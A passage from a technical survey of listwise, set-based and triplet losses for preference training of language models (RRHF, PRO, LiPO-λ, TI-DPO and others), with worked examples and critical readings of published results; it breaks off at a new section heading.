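In a second experiment, the language model being trained generated the candidates, and a fixed reward model ranked them. Increasing the number of candidates from two to four did not help by itself. The reward model scored the larger trained model's response higher than the starting model's on 67.2% of prompts when training used two candidates and on 65.6% when it used four. With ρ at 0.05, these figures rose to 69.5% and 71.9%. The smaller model did best with ρ at 0.02, which gave 62.9% with two candidates and 64.1% with four.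 GPT-4 also judged the trained models' responses against the dataset's chosen ones. At the same settings, using four candidates instead of two raised the win rate from 27.7% to 28.9% for the larger model and from 10.2% to 10.5% for the smaller one.

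## Other losses for ranked lists and sets

Several methods train on a whole ranking with listwise losses other than Plackett-Luce. A listwise loss scores all the responses to a prompt together. Many of these losses come from learning to rank, the study of how to train search engines to put the most relevant documents first. Here the prompt replaces the search query, and the responses replace the documents.

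Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, and the original experiments used models with at most 11 billion parameters. The results are useful for comparing losses but show little about current models. In almost all the experiments, a reward model graded the lists.

### Penalizing misordered pairs

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, proposed one of the simplest losses. It scores each response by p, the average log-probability that the model being trained gives to its tokens. Whenever the model scores the worse of two responses higher, the loss adds the difference:

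loss = sum over all pairs of max(0, p(worse) − p(better)).

A second term trains the model to imitate the best response in the list. There is no reference policy.

Suppose the scores for the three explanations of why the sky is blue are −1.2 for the clear A, −1.0 for the vague B and −1.5 for the muddled C. Only A and B are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.2, and training raises A and lowers B until A scores just above B. Pairs in the right order add nothing to the loss, so B can end up anywhere between A and C. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) argues that the loss pushes down the worse response in every misordered pair equally hard, however small the error, which can harm the model. Yuan and colleagues found that multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 gave worse results.

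The RRHF experiments trained Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on lists of six responses. Each list contained four of the model's own responses and the chosen and rejected responses from Anthropic's human preference dataset, and a reward model ranked all six. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, RRHF avoids reinforcement learning but still depends on a reward model. Training raised the model's average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, equal to that of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. In 100 human comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48.

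The average reward rose to −0.96 with a different way of sampling responses, close to the −0.97 from picking the best of four responses from the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues found that a trained model's reward generally came close to the highest reward among its training samples, and they describe RRHF as a "best-of-n learner". This suggests that the quality of the best response in each list mattered more than the order of the others.

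### PRO and its likeness to Plackett-Luce

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PRO, which contrasts each response with all those ranked below it. The formula for these contrasts is exactly the Plackett-Luce likelihood, though Song and colleagues derived it by extending the Bradley-Terry loss and noted the resemblance afterwards. Unlike the Plackett-Luce version of DPO, PRO uses the average log-probability per token instead of the implicit reward, and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the top response.

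They also noticed that the loss treats a slightly worse response like a much worse one. To correct this, they multiply each lower response's score by the gap between its reward and the top response's reward, as given by the reward model. They multiply the top response's own score by the largest of these gaps. When A is contrasted with B and C, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, this doubles the scores of A and C and leaves B's score unchanged.

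The formula is meant to push C down harder than B, but it doesn't always do so. The scores are log-probabilities, which are negative, so doubling them makes them lower. If all three responses have an average log-probability of −1, the formula pushes B down by 0.58 and C by only 0.42. C gets the harder push only when the average is above −0.69, which means a typical token probability above 50%. Song and colleagues still report that the change improved results, especially when they left out the imitation term.

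Their main experiment used LLaMA-7B and the same Anthropic dataset. They first trained on the original pairs and then on lists of three, which they made by adding a response from Alpaca or ChatGPT and re-sorting the list with a reward model. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 100, that a second reward model gave to the trained models' responses.

| Training data | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
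| Original pairs | 52.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| Three responses, one from Alpaca | 59.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| Three responses, one from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 63.1 | 68.0 |

PRO led DPO by 2.6 points on pairs, where there is no middle response, so much of its advantage must come from its different score or its imitation term. With three responses, it trailed DPO slightly on the Alpaca lists and led by 3.9 points on the ChatGPT lists. The source of the extra response made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Replacing Alpaca's response with ChatGPT's raised every method by 5 to 9 points without making the lists longer.

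### Weighting each pair by the cost of a swap

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, use the grades that DPO and Plackett-Luce ignore. Their preferred method, LiPO-λ, keeps the DPO loss for every pair in the list but multiplies it by a weight:

w(i, j) = |G(i) − G(j)| × |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|,

where G(i) = 2^ψ(i) − 1 and D(i) = log₂(1 + rank of i).

G is called the gain and D the discount. The label ψ, between 0 and 1, is the response's average chance of beating the responses in the list, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The rank is the response's current place in the list when sorted by the model's implicit rewards, so the weights change during training.

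The weight equals the change in discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality, when the two responses swap places. DCG is the sum of G(i)/D(i) over the list, so good responses add more when they are near the top. Normalized DCG (NDCG) is DCG divided by its highest possible value for the same responses, so it is 1 for a perfect order.

For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C labels of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, and gains of 0.63, 0.41 and 0.23. If the model already has them in the right order, the swaps cost:

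| Swap | Fall in DCG (the pair's weight) | NDCG after the swap | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.079 | 0.92 | 26% |
| B and C | 0.024 | 0.98 | 8% |
| A and C | 0.201 | 0.80 | 66% |

Swapping A and C incurs the largest penalty. The two pairs that contain the middle response, B, get 34% of the weight, compared with 67% if all three pairs counted equally. Most of that 34% comes from the comparison between A and B, because first place matters more than second or third.

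The ordinary pairwise loss and Plackett-Luce both leave B about halfway between A and C when every ranking is the same. With these weights, training makes the A–B gap about 1.2 wider than the B–C gap, so B settles closer to C. If B's reward is 1.9 instead of 1, the weight on A and B falls to 0.008 and the weight on B and C rises to 0.045. The A–B gap is then about 1.7 narrower than the B–C gap, so B settles closer to A. LiPO-λ can therefore treat a middle response that is nearly as good as the best differently from one that is clearly worse, but only if the labels include that difference.

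Human rankings don't provide such labels, so Liu, Qin and colleagues give the better response in each pair a winning probability of 1. Any list of three then gets labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, and B ends up closer to C even if B is almost as good as A.

In the main experiment, a T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses per prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair. Every method used all eight responses for training. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained model's output to the dataset's reference text. The last two columns give results for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model.

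| Loss | Summaries, 770M | Dialogue, 770M | Summaries, 11B | Dialogue, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 67.1 | 43.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 | 83.8 | 69.8 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about one point. LiPO-λ led in every comparison, but its only large lead was on dialogue with the small model. Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all pairs, which fits the small efficiency gain that Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts. The human evaluation favoured LiPO-λ more clearly. Raters chose its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

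On the summarization data, most methods improved with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew to eight. Fixing either the gain difference or the discount difference at 1 made LiPO-λ perform worse.

One experiment used human-ranked lists of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference text, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

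### Training on a smooth version of NDCG

A developer can't train on NDCG directly, because it is flat except where two responses trade places. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) use a smooth approximation in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. They later renamed the method permutative preference alignment.

Their approximation replaces sorting with a table of weights for how strongly each response belongs in each place. If responses A, B and C have implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the weights for first place are 0.72 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.01 for C. For second place, B has 0.58 and the others have 0.21 each. A further step rescales the table so that each response's weights also add up to one. The gain in each place is a weighted average of the responses' gains, so it changes smoothly as the rewards change. A lower temperature brings the weights closer to 0 and 1.

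Performance tended to decline as the temperature fell, even though a lower temperature approximates NDCG more accurately. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the lists contained several good responses with similar grades, and that forcing them into a strict order can make some of them less probable. A closer approximation also brings back NDCG's flat stretches, and the model learns nothing from lists that fall on them.

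Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, smooth the same measure with a different method, which sorts the list through a series of comparisons between neighbours and replaces each swap with a partial swap. It also requires a larger margin between responses whose ranks are further apart. If the responses are ranked A, B, C, then A must beat C by more than it beats B. But the base margin depends only on rank, so the one between A and B would be the same if B were nearly as good as A.

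### Good sets against bad sets

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, divide the list into a chosen set and a rejected set and ignore the order within each. If h(y) is the implicit reward, the loss is

loss = −log [ sum of e^h(y) over the chosen set / sum of e^h(y) over all responses ].

This loss is ordinary DPO when each set has one response. When the chosen set contains only A, it is the loss for the first choice in a Plackett-Luce ranking.

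How the loss treats the middle response, B, depends on where the developer sets the cutoff between chosen and rejected responses. When all implicit rewards are zero, B gets an upward push of 0.17 if it is in the chosen set, the same as A, and a downward push of 0.33 if it is in the rejected set, the same as C. A small difference in grade can therefore reverse the push on B.

A weighted version splits the responses at their mean grade and gives more weight to those far from it. With grades of 2, 1 and 0, B is at the mean, and the rule puts it in the rejected set with no extra weight. If the weighting constant is 1, the downward push on B falls from 0.33 to 0.16. This limits the harm when a response near the mean is put in the wrong set.

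Gupta and colleagues first trained on the existing responses in UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| One chosen response against the rest | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| Chosen set against rejected set | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Sets with weights | 20.3 | 20.1 |

On Arena Hard, DPO and the weighted version were nearly equal, at 12.7 and 12.8 for Mistral and 18.5 each for Llama 3.

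In a second experiment, instruction-tuned models wrote five new responses per prompt. Gupta and colleagues used the top two as the chosen set and the bottom two as the rejected set, and discarded the middle one. Llama 3 reached 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. However, the researchers copied the DPO figure from an earlier paper instead of training DPO on their own graded samples, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. In a separate test with Llama 3, performance rose steadily as responses per prompt increased from two to eight.

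### Divergence-based ranked alignment

The most recent of these methods, from *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026), treats every response in a ranking as partly a winner and partly a loser. It builds one distribution that favours high-ranked responses and another that favours low-ranked ones, then trains the model to estimate how much the two differ (their divergence).

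Higher ranks get more weight as winners, and comparisons between distant ranks count for more. In a list of three, the winner weights are 6/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 0 for C, and the loser weights are 0, 2/9 and 7/9. Each choice of divergence gives a different loss. The two that worked best add up the following terms over the responses, where W is the winner weight, L the loser weight and h the implicit reward:

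- Reverse KL: W e^(−h) + L h
- Total variation: ½ (L − W) σ(h)

Unlike DPO, these losses contain no reward gaps. Each response has its own term, and only the weights depend on the ranking.

Haldar and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, a better response never ends up with a lower implicit reward than a worse one, though the two can be equal. If annotators rank A, B and C according to the Plackett-Luce model, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reverse KL loss is lowest at implicit rewards of 1.64, 0.09 and −1.52, which keeps B in the middle. Averaged over those rankings, B's winner weight is 0.33 and its loser weight is 0.30. Because B's winner weight is larger, the total variation loss keeps falling as B's reward rises, just as it does for A. In the limit, total variation therefore divides responses into only two groups, good and bad.

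The experiments used 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Five generators, based on four models, each responded to every prompt, and a reward model ranked the five responses. The researchers trained base models, which had no earlier instruction training. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini preferred the trained model's response to its base model's. Mallows is an earlier method that uses distances between rankings.

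| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| Reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| Total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

Part of these large differences may reflect how quickly a base model learns to answer at all with each loss. Training lasted only about 100 updates, with the same learning rate for every method. In the sample outputs, the Plackett-Luce model sometimes repeats the question or a single token until it reaches the length limit, so it had not yet learned to hold a conversation.

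Haldar and colleagues also compared how well the trained models' probabilities ordered new lists of five responses. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relationship.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
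| Total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| Reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

With the same number of updates, keeping the ranking whole improved on DPO by only 0.005 to 0.014. The divergence losses improved on it by more. For the 7-billion-parameter model, total variation improved the overall order but slightly reduced how often the model put the best response first, from 29.3% to 28.4%, while Plackett-Luce raised this figure to 30.5%. We would expect the total variation result from a loss that separates good responses from bad ones without distinguishing among the good ones.

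The method can't represent ties. Of the 3,854 complete rankings, 444 contained an exact tie, partly because the reward model used low-precision arithmetic. The researchers removed these, along with every ranking in which two adjacent responses differed by less than 0.5 points of reward. This left 2,279 rankings, a loss of about 41%. They mention inconsistent judges and preference cycles as challenges for ranked data but don't address them. Their theory assumes that a single hidden quality score determines the order, so it can't account for either.

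### Whether the order in the middle matters

For each loss, the next table gives the push on the middle response, B, as a fraction of the upward push on A at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. A negative number means the loss pushes B down.

| Loss | B halfway (2, 1, 0) | B nearly as good as A (2, 1.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A over C only | 0 | 0 |
| A over B, A over C | −0.50 | −0.50 |
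| All three pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Divergence-based | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| LiPO-λ or smooth NDCG | −0.05 | +0.83 |
| Sets divided at the mean grade | −0.50 | +1.00 |

The LiPO-λ figures average over the possible ways of breaking the initial tie in ranks. Only the last two rows change with B's quality, because only those losses use the grades. LiPO-λ and smooth NDCG push each response in proportion to how far its gain is from the list's average, so a middling response gets almost no push and a good second response gets nearly as much as the best one.

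The second row treats B as no better than C, so it should do poorly if the main benefit of a list is the order of its middle responses. Zhao and colleagues tested this with lists of eight responses. They combined existing UltraFeedback responses with new ones from a Llama model, had a reward model grade them, and trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. The table averages four win rates against the starting model, two from reward models and two from GPT-4 Turbo.

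| Training | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| Best against each of the others | 58.1 | 79.2 |
| All pairs | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| LiPO-λ weights | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| Smooth NDCG | 60.2 | 80.9 |

For Mistral, comparing the best response with all seven others instead of only the worst added almost 12 points. Adding comparisons among those seven lowered the result by 1 point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a variety of rejected responses matters more than a variety of chosen ones. The losses that use grades did slightly better than the one-against-many version, by less than 2 points for Mistral.

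Even the 12-point gain may not come from using more responses. The single pair always used the worst of the eight, which may be so poor that the model learns little from the comparison. Zhao and colleagues give this explanation and note that list length has minimal effect on the one-against-many loss when the other responses are chosen at random. Pairing the best response with one random alternative might therefore have produced much of the gain, but they did not report that comparison.

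In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, comparing one chosen response against the rest did worse than DPO with Mistral and barely better with Llama 3, while dividing the responses into two sets improved results with both models. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because UltraFeedback has only four responses per prompt and Gupta and colleagues' loss combines the rejected responses into one sum instead of averaging separate comparisons. Still, the benefit of the sets suggests that it helps to know which middle responses are good enough to encourage, even without their exact order.

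Zhao and colleagues also limited NDCG to the top four places in a list of eight. For the small model, this lowered the win rate, measured with one of the reward models, from 64.3% to 61.9%, about the same as the win rate from training on lists of four. The lower half of the list therefore contributed something, but this test removes both the lower responses' places and much of their influence. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of keeping the same eight responses, leaving the best and worst in place and shuffling the six between them.

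## Triplets and other methods with a separate role for the middle response

The losses for ranked lists apply one formula to every response, so a middle response's rank or grade determines how training affects it. A few methods instead give a third response a separate role. TI-DPO takes its loss from metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together. Other methods add a third label, such as a "gold" response above the usual pair or a grade of "normal" between good and bad.

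### The triplet loss

A triplet contains an anchor, a positive and a negative. In face recognition, the anchor might be a photo of one person, the positive another photo of the same person, and the negative a photo of someone else. The model turns each photo into a point, and the loss is

loss = max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α),

where D is a distance and α is a fixed margin. If the positive is 1.0 from the anchor, the negative is 1.2 away and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. Training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away until the negative is at least 0.5 farther from the anchor. After that the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. The formula depends only on which item is nearer, and neither item has to be better than the other.

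### How TI-DPO works

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* combines a triplet loss with a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. For each preference pair, training has five steps:

1. The model reads each response and predicts the token that would come next. Gradients measure how strongly this prediction depends on each token in the response, and these scores are rescaled to add up to one.
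2. A bell curve centred on the middle of the response supplies a second set of weights. The final weights are 70% gradient score and 30% bell curve.
3. The DPO loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by its weight. A log-ratio is the log of the trained model's probability of the token divided by the reference policy's. Ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of one.
4. The model being trained generates a new response, using the chosen response as its starting context. This response is the anchor.
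5. The triplet loss compares the anchor's log-ratios with those of the chosen and rejected responses, position by position. Each distance is the sum of the squared differences. The total loss is the weighted DPO loss plus 0.1 times the triplet loss.

The gradient scores measure what influences the model's next prediction, which may differ from what made annotators prefer a response. The bell curve may also supply more than 30% of the total weight, because its published formula does not make its values add up to one. If the code follows the formula, the curve would supply about 96% of the weight in a 100-token response.

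The paper calls the anchor an "intermediate" response and illustrates it with a user who has a headache. The preferred answer recommends prompt medical attention, the intermediate one suggests resting and seeing a doctor if the symptoms get worse, and the non-preferred one recommends taking painkillers casually. The training data contain only pairs, not rankings of three like this example, and no person has graded the anchor. The loss would treat the anchor the same way even if it were better than the chosen response or worse than the rejected one.

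### What the triplet term does to each response

According to the gradient in the paper's appendix, the triplet loss raises the anchor's log-ratio whenever the loss is above zero. The increase is proportional to the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one and does not depend on the anchor's own quality. The table shows the pushes for single-token responses, with a margin of 0.5 and before multiplying by 0.1.

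| Log-ratios (chosen, anchor, rejected) | Triplet loss | Push on chosen | Push on anchor | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 3.5 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 1, 2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the anchor is halfway between the other two responses, as we would expect of a middle response. The term raises the anchor and lowers the chosen response to bring them closer together. In the second row, the anchor is below both, so the term raises the rejected response to move it away from the anchor. The DPO part of the loss works against both effects, since it always raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. In the third row, the anchor is above the chosen response and the term does nothing. It also does nothing at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero.

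Responses with similar log-ratios need not be similar in quality. A log-ratio measures how much training has changed a token's probability, so if training has barely affected a correct explanation and a false one, both have log-ratios near zero and the distance between them is small. Comparing tokens by position is also a problem, because it matches the fifth token of the anchor with the fifth token of the chosen response even when the two sentences have nothing in common at that point.

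### Results for TI-DPO

The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and averaged their scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Reported average |
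|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.5 | 66.8 | 44.8 | 57.7 |
| GRPO | 65.1 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 62.1 |
| TI-DPO | 65.1 | 71.1 | 49.7 | 62.3 |

TI-DPO clearly beat DPO. Its reported lead over GRPO doesn't match the scores for the individual models, which show TI-DPO tying GRPO on one model and trailing slightly on two. TI-DPO's scores on those models average just under 62.0, but the combined table overstates its results on three of the six benchmarks. TI-DPO did better than GRPO on coding, truthfulness and instruction following, and worse on the other three benchmarks.

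The researchers tested the parts of the method on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by removing or replacing them one at a time. The averages below cover six categories of ability.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60.7 |
| No bell curve | 58.5 |
| No triplet loss | 58.3 |
| Equal token weights | 56.6 |
| Random token weights | 55.2 |
| Starting model | 54.0 |

The triplet loss added 2.4 points, less than the 4.1 from the token weights. This gain doesn't show that an intermediate response helps, because removing the triplet loss also removes the model's own responses from training. Raising the probability of those responses could have an effect whatever their quality. A more direct test would keep the loss and replace the anchor with responses that people had graded as good, middling or bad.

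The paper also gives a proof that TI-DPO has a lower expected loss than DPO. Unimportant tokens add noise to the reward gap, and giving them weights below one reduces that noise. Because the DPO loss is convex, less noise around the same average gap means a lower average loss.

However, a lower value under a different loss function does not show that a model is better aligned. Doubling every token weight would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and lower the loss from 0.31 to 0.13 without changing the model. The proof assumes that the average gap stays the same, but weights below one shrink it. Setting every weight to zero would remove the noise, but the model would learn nothing from the pair. The proof also leaves out the triplet term, which can only add to the loss. The benchmark scores are therefore much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

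### A gold response above the pair

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, use data in which all three responses have been ranked: gold over chosen over rejected. The chosen response is now the middle one. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected)) − c log π(gold),

where π is the trained model's probability of a response and c sets the weight of the last term. The first term resembles DPO without the reference policy, and the second trains the model to imitate the gold response.

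The data rank the gold response above the chosen one, but the loss never compares the two. If A is gold, B chosen and C rejected, training raises the probability of both A and B, and B could end up more probable than A. A Plackett-Luce ranking does compare them, because it models choosing A from all three responses and then choosing B over C.

Saeidi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback responses that GPT-4 had scored. For most tests, they required a 0.5-point difference between gold and chosen responses and between chosen and rejected ones. The DPO models imitated gold responses in a separate stage before training on pairs. Every model in the table used 10,000 prompts for its preference comparisons. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and MixEval-Hard contains difficult questions with known answers.

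| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Arena-Hard | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO after 10,000 gold responses | 36.7 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 25.9 |
| DPO after 20,000 gold responses | 49.8 | 35.8 | 7.1 | 28.5 |
| DPO after 40,000 gold responses | 46.8 | 32.3 | 7.8 | 25.2 |
| Triple preference optimization | 52.2 | 37.8 | 6.7 | 31.2 |
| The same, with gold and chosen tied | 51.5 | 37.8 | 8.2 | 32.0 |

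With the same 10,000 gold responses, Saeidi and colleagues' method beat DPO by 15.5 points on GSM8K. Much of that lead may come from avoiding the separate imitation stage, after which the model scored only 27.7. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.2 on the same benchmark. If Saeidi and colleagues started from that model, as their setup suggests, their method preserved a skill that the imitation stage damaged. Doubling the number of gold responses removed most of DPO's deficit.

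The last row comes from prompts for which GPT-4 gave the gold and chosen responses the same score. The results barely changed, so the method seems to work with two good responses and a worse one, without a middle response.

In another test, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair but left the gold responses unchanged. DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard fell to zero, while triple preference optimization did worse than before but still worked. This suggests that the method's robustness comes mainly from its imitation term, which is also the researchers' explanation.

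In a second experiment, which began with an instruction-tuned model, a reward model ranked five responses per prompt. The best was always gold and the worst always rejected. Saeidi and colleagues varied which of the other three they used as the chosen response:

| Chosen response | GSM8K | Arena-Hard | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of five | 77.2 | 42.0 | 40.4 |
| Third of five | 77.8 | 42.4 | 41.9 |
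| Fourth of five | 78.2 | 38.9 | 38.6 |

They consider the third response the best choice, and suggest that the method tolerates errors in the reward model's scores. The evidence for preferring the third response to the second is weak, since the 0.4-point difference on Arena-Hard amounts to two of its 500 prompts. Using the fourth response instead of the third lowered scores on Arena-Hard and MixEval-Hard by more than 3 points, but did not lower mathematics scores. The drop makes sense because the loss then raises the probability of the second-worst response in the set.

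### Edited responses in Llama 3

Llama 3's annotators either rewrote the chosen response themselves or gave the model feedback and asked it for a revision. The edited response ranks first, so the chosen one is again in the middle.

An edited response usually shares much of its text with the original. If an annotator prefers the vague explanation B to the muddled C and then adds the missing detail to B, comparing B with its edited version shows what B lacked more precisely than comparing it with an unrelated answer could. But ranking the edited version above B is correct only if the edit improved B, and Meta does not describe a second comparison to check this.

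Meta trained the reward model on these rankings with a pairwise loss but doesn't explain how it divided three responses into pairs. If it used all three pairs, the chosen response stayed in the middle of the ranking. Meta reported that combining each prompt with all its responses, in random order, in one training example made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

The Llama 3 version of DPO adds a term, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Like triple preference optimization, it combines imitation with preference learning, but it uses the same response as both gold and chosen. Meta added the term to keep response formatting stable and to stop the probability of chosen responses from falling. Meta does not say whether edited responses were used as the chosen responses in DPO.

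Editing had a different purpose in the data for tool use, such as calling a search engine. Annotators picked the better of two messages or, if both had major problems, edited one. The original message in an edited pair is unacceptable but ranks just below an acceptable one.

Llama 3 shows that a developer can collect a third level as part of ordinary annotation, but Meta published no comparison of models trained with and without edited responses that would show how much the third level helps.

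### Good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a third, middle grade, "normal", in a reward model. It grades each response separately, regardless of which response it appears with, whereas ordinal regression on pairs divides the reward gap between the two responses into levels.

The reward model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, using the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its score is higher when both scores are drawn independently:

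P(chosen over rejected) = sum of p(i) q(j) over all scores i > j,

where p and q are the score probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. With no other labels, training moves chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. The grades add a target range for each response: 7 to 9 for good, 4 to 6 for normal and 1 to 3 for bad.

Suppose B is normal and C is bad, and the model gives B a 0.5 chance of scoring 4 to 6 and C a 0.6 chance of scoring 1 to 3. In the simplest version, the loss is −log(0.5 × 0.6), or 1.20. If the model rates B as probably excellent, with only a 0.1 chance of scoring 4 to 6, the loss rises to 2.81, even though B still ranks above C. This loss therefore penalizes overrating a middle response, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would reward it in this pair.

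The simplest version does not reward a wider gap between scores that are already within their target ranges. The final version accepts more combinations of scores, which moves the scores of chosen responses towards the top of their range and those of rejected responses towards the bottom. A normal response's score moves towards 6 when it is preferred and towards 4 when it is not.

The researchers trained Qwen models on 130,000 pairs. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers changed the grade to "bad" for answers to mathematics and coding problems that they found to be wrong. The table compares training with and without grades. The overall score averages four reward-model benchmarks. One of them, PPE Correctness, tests whether the model can identify correct answers. The last two columns cover RewardBench's questions on mathematics and code.

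| Model size | Overall, no grades | Overall, grades | PPE Correctness, no grades | PPE Correctness, grades | RewardBench reasoning, no grades | RewardBench reasoning, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 92.2 | 86.5 |
| 14B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 84.6 |
| 32B | 74.2 | 73.9 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 96.7 | 88.4 |
| 72B | 73.1 | 73.8 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 93.0 | 87.1 |

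The grades made almost no difference overall. The researchers suggest that they helped on PPE Correctness because people had checked the grades for verifiable tasks, while errors in GPT-4o's other grades hurt results elsewhere. That explanation doesn't fit the last two columns, where the largest losses, of 6 to 12 points, were also on mathematics and code.

Human grades worked better in a test on role-playing dialogues. Six experts graded 31,000 examples, and the researchers kept a grade only if at least two experts agreed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples and an equal number of ungraded general pairs averaged 68.1 over four measures without the grades and 70.2 with them. Using the grades to weight each pair raised an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's average from 66.3 to 67.9, so part of the benefit doesn't require the new model.

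Only about 6% of the responses in this test set are graded normal, since a response picked at random is good 25.5% of the time and not bad (good or normal) 31.3% of the time. In a separate check of absolute scores, the researchers showed that the model gave high scores to 100 excellent responses and low scores to 100 poor ones, but they did not include a set of normal ones. When they narrowed the normal range from three scores to two in another test, the overall result changed by only 0.1 points.

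Three grades are also too coarse to replace comparisons. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the grades scored 70.6 overall, compared with 74.2 for the model trained on pairs without grades. The grade-only model's reward was the average of 2, 5 and 8, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

An average score of 5 can still mean two things. The model may give a high probability to middling scores, or it may give equal probability to 1 and 9 because people disagree about the response. The full set of probabilities distinguishes these cases, but the researchers use only the average as the reward.

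### Order and similarity

A triplet loss makes the anchor closer to one response than to the other, but the anchor doesn't have to lie between them. If A has a reward of 2, C has a reward of 0, and the anchor B must be closer to A than to C by at least 0.5, any reward of at least 1.25 for B satisfies the loss. B could have a reward of 3, which would rank it above A. If B should have a reward of 1, halfway between them, the loss pushes its reward up towards A's. Expressing the order A over B over C takes two comparisons, A over B and B over C, or a ranking loss that contains both.

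A triplet can express that order if its anchor, A, is labeled as the best response and the distance between responses measures their difference in quality on a single scale. Then "B is closer to A than C is" means the same as "B is better than C". The anchor in TI-DPO does not have such a label.

Most distances between texts don't measure quality. "Air scatters blue light more than red" and "air scatters red light more than blue" contain the same words, but only the first is true. The edited responses for Llama 3 can also be close to the originals in wording while ranking above them. A triplet loss is better suited to judgments about similarity, such as which of two summaries is closer in style to a reference. Converting that judgment into a chosen-rejected pair would add a claim about quality that the annotator never made.

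## Choosing one pair from many graded responses

Listwise losses use the order or grades of all the responses to a prompt, but most developers who grade several responses still train on a single pair. The grades then affect training only through the developer's choice of pair.

### Best against worst

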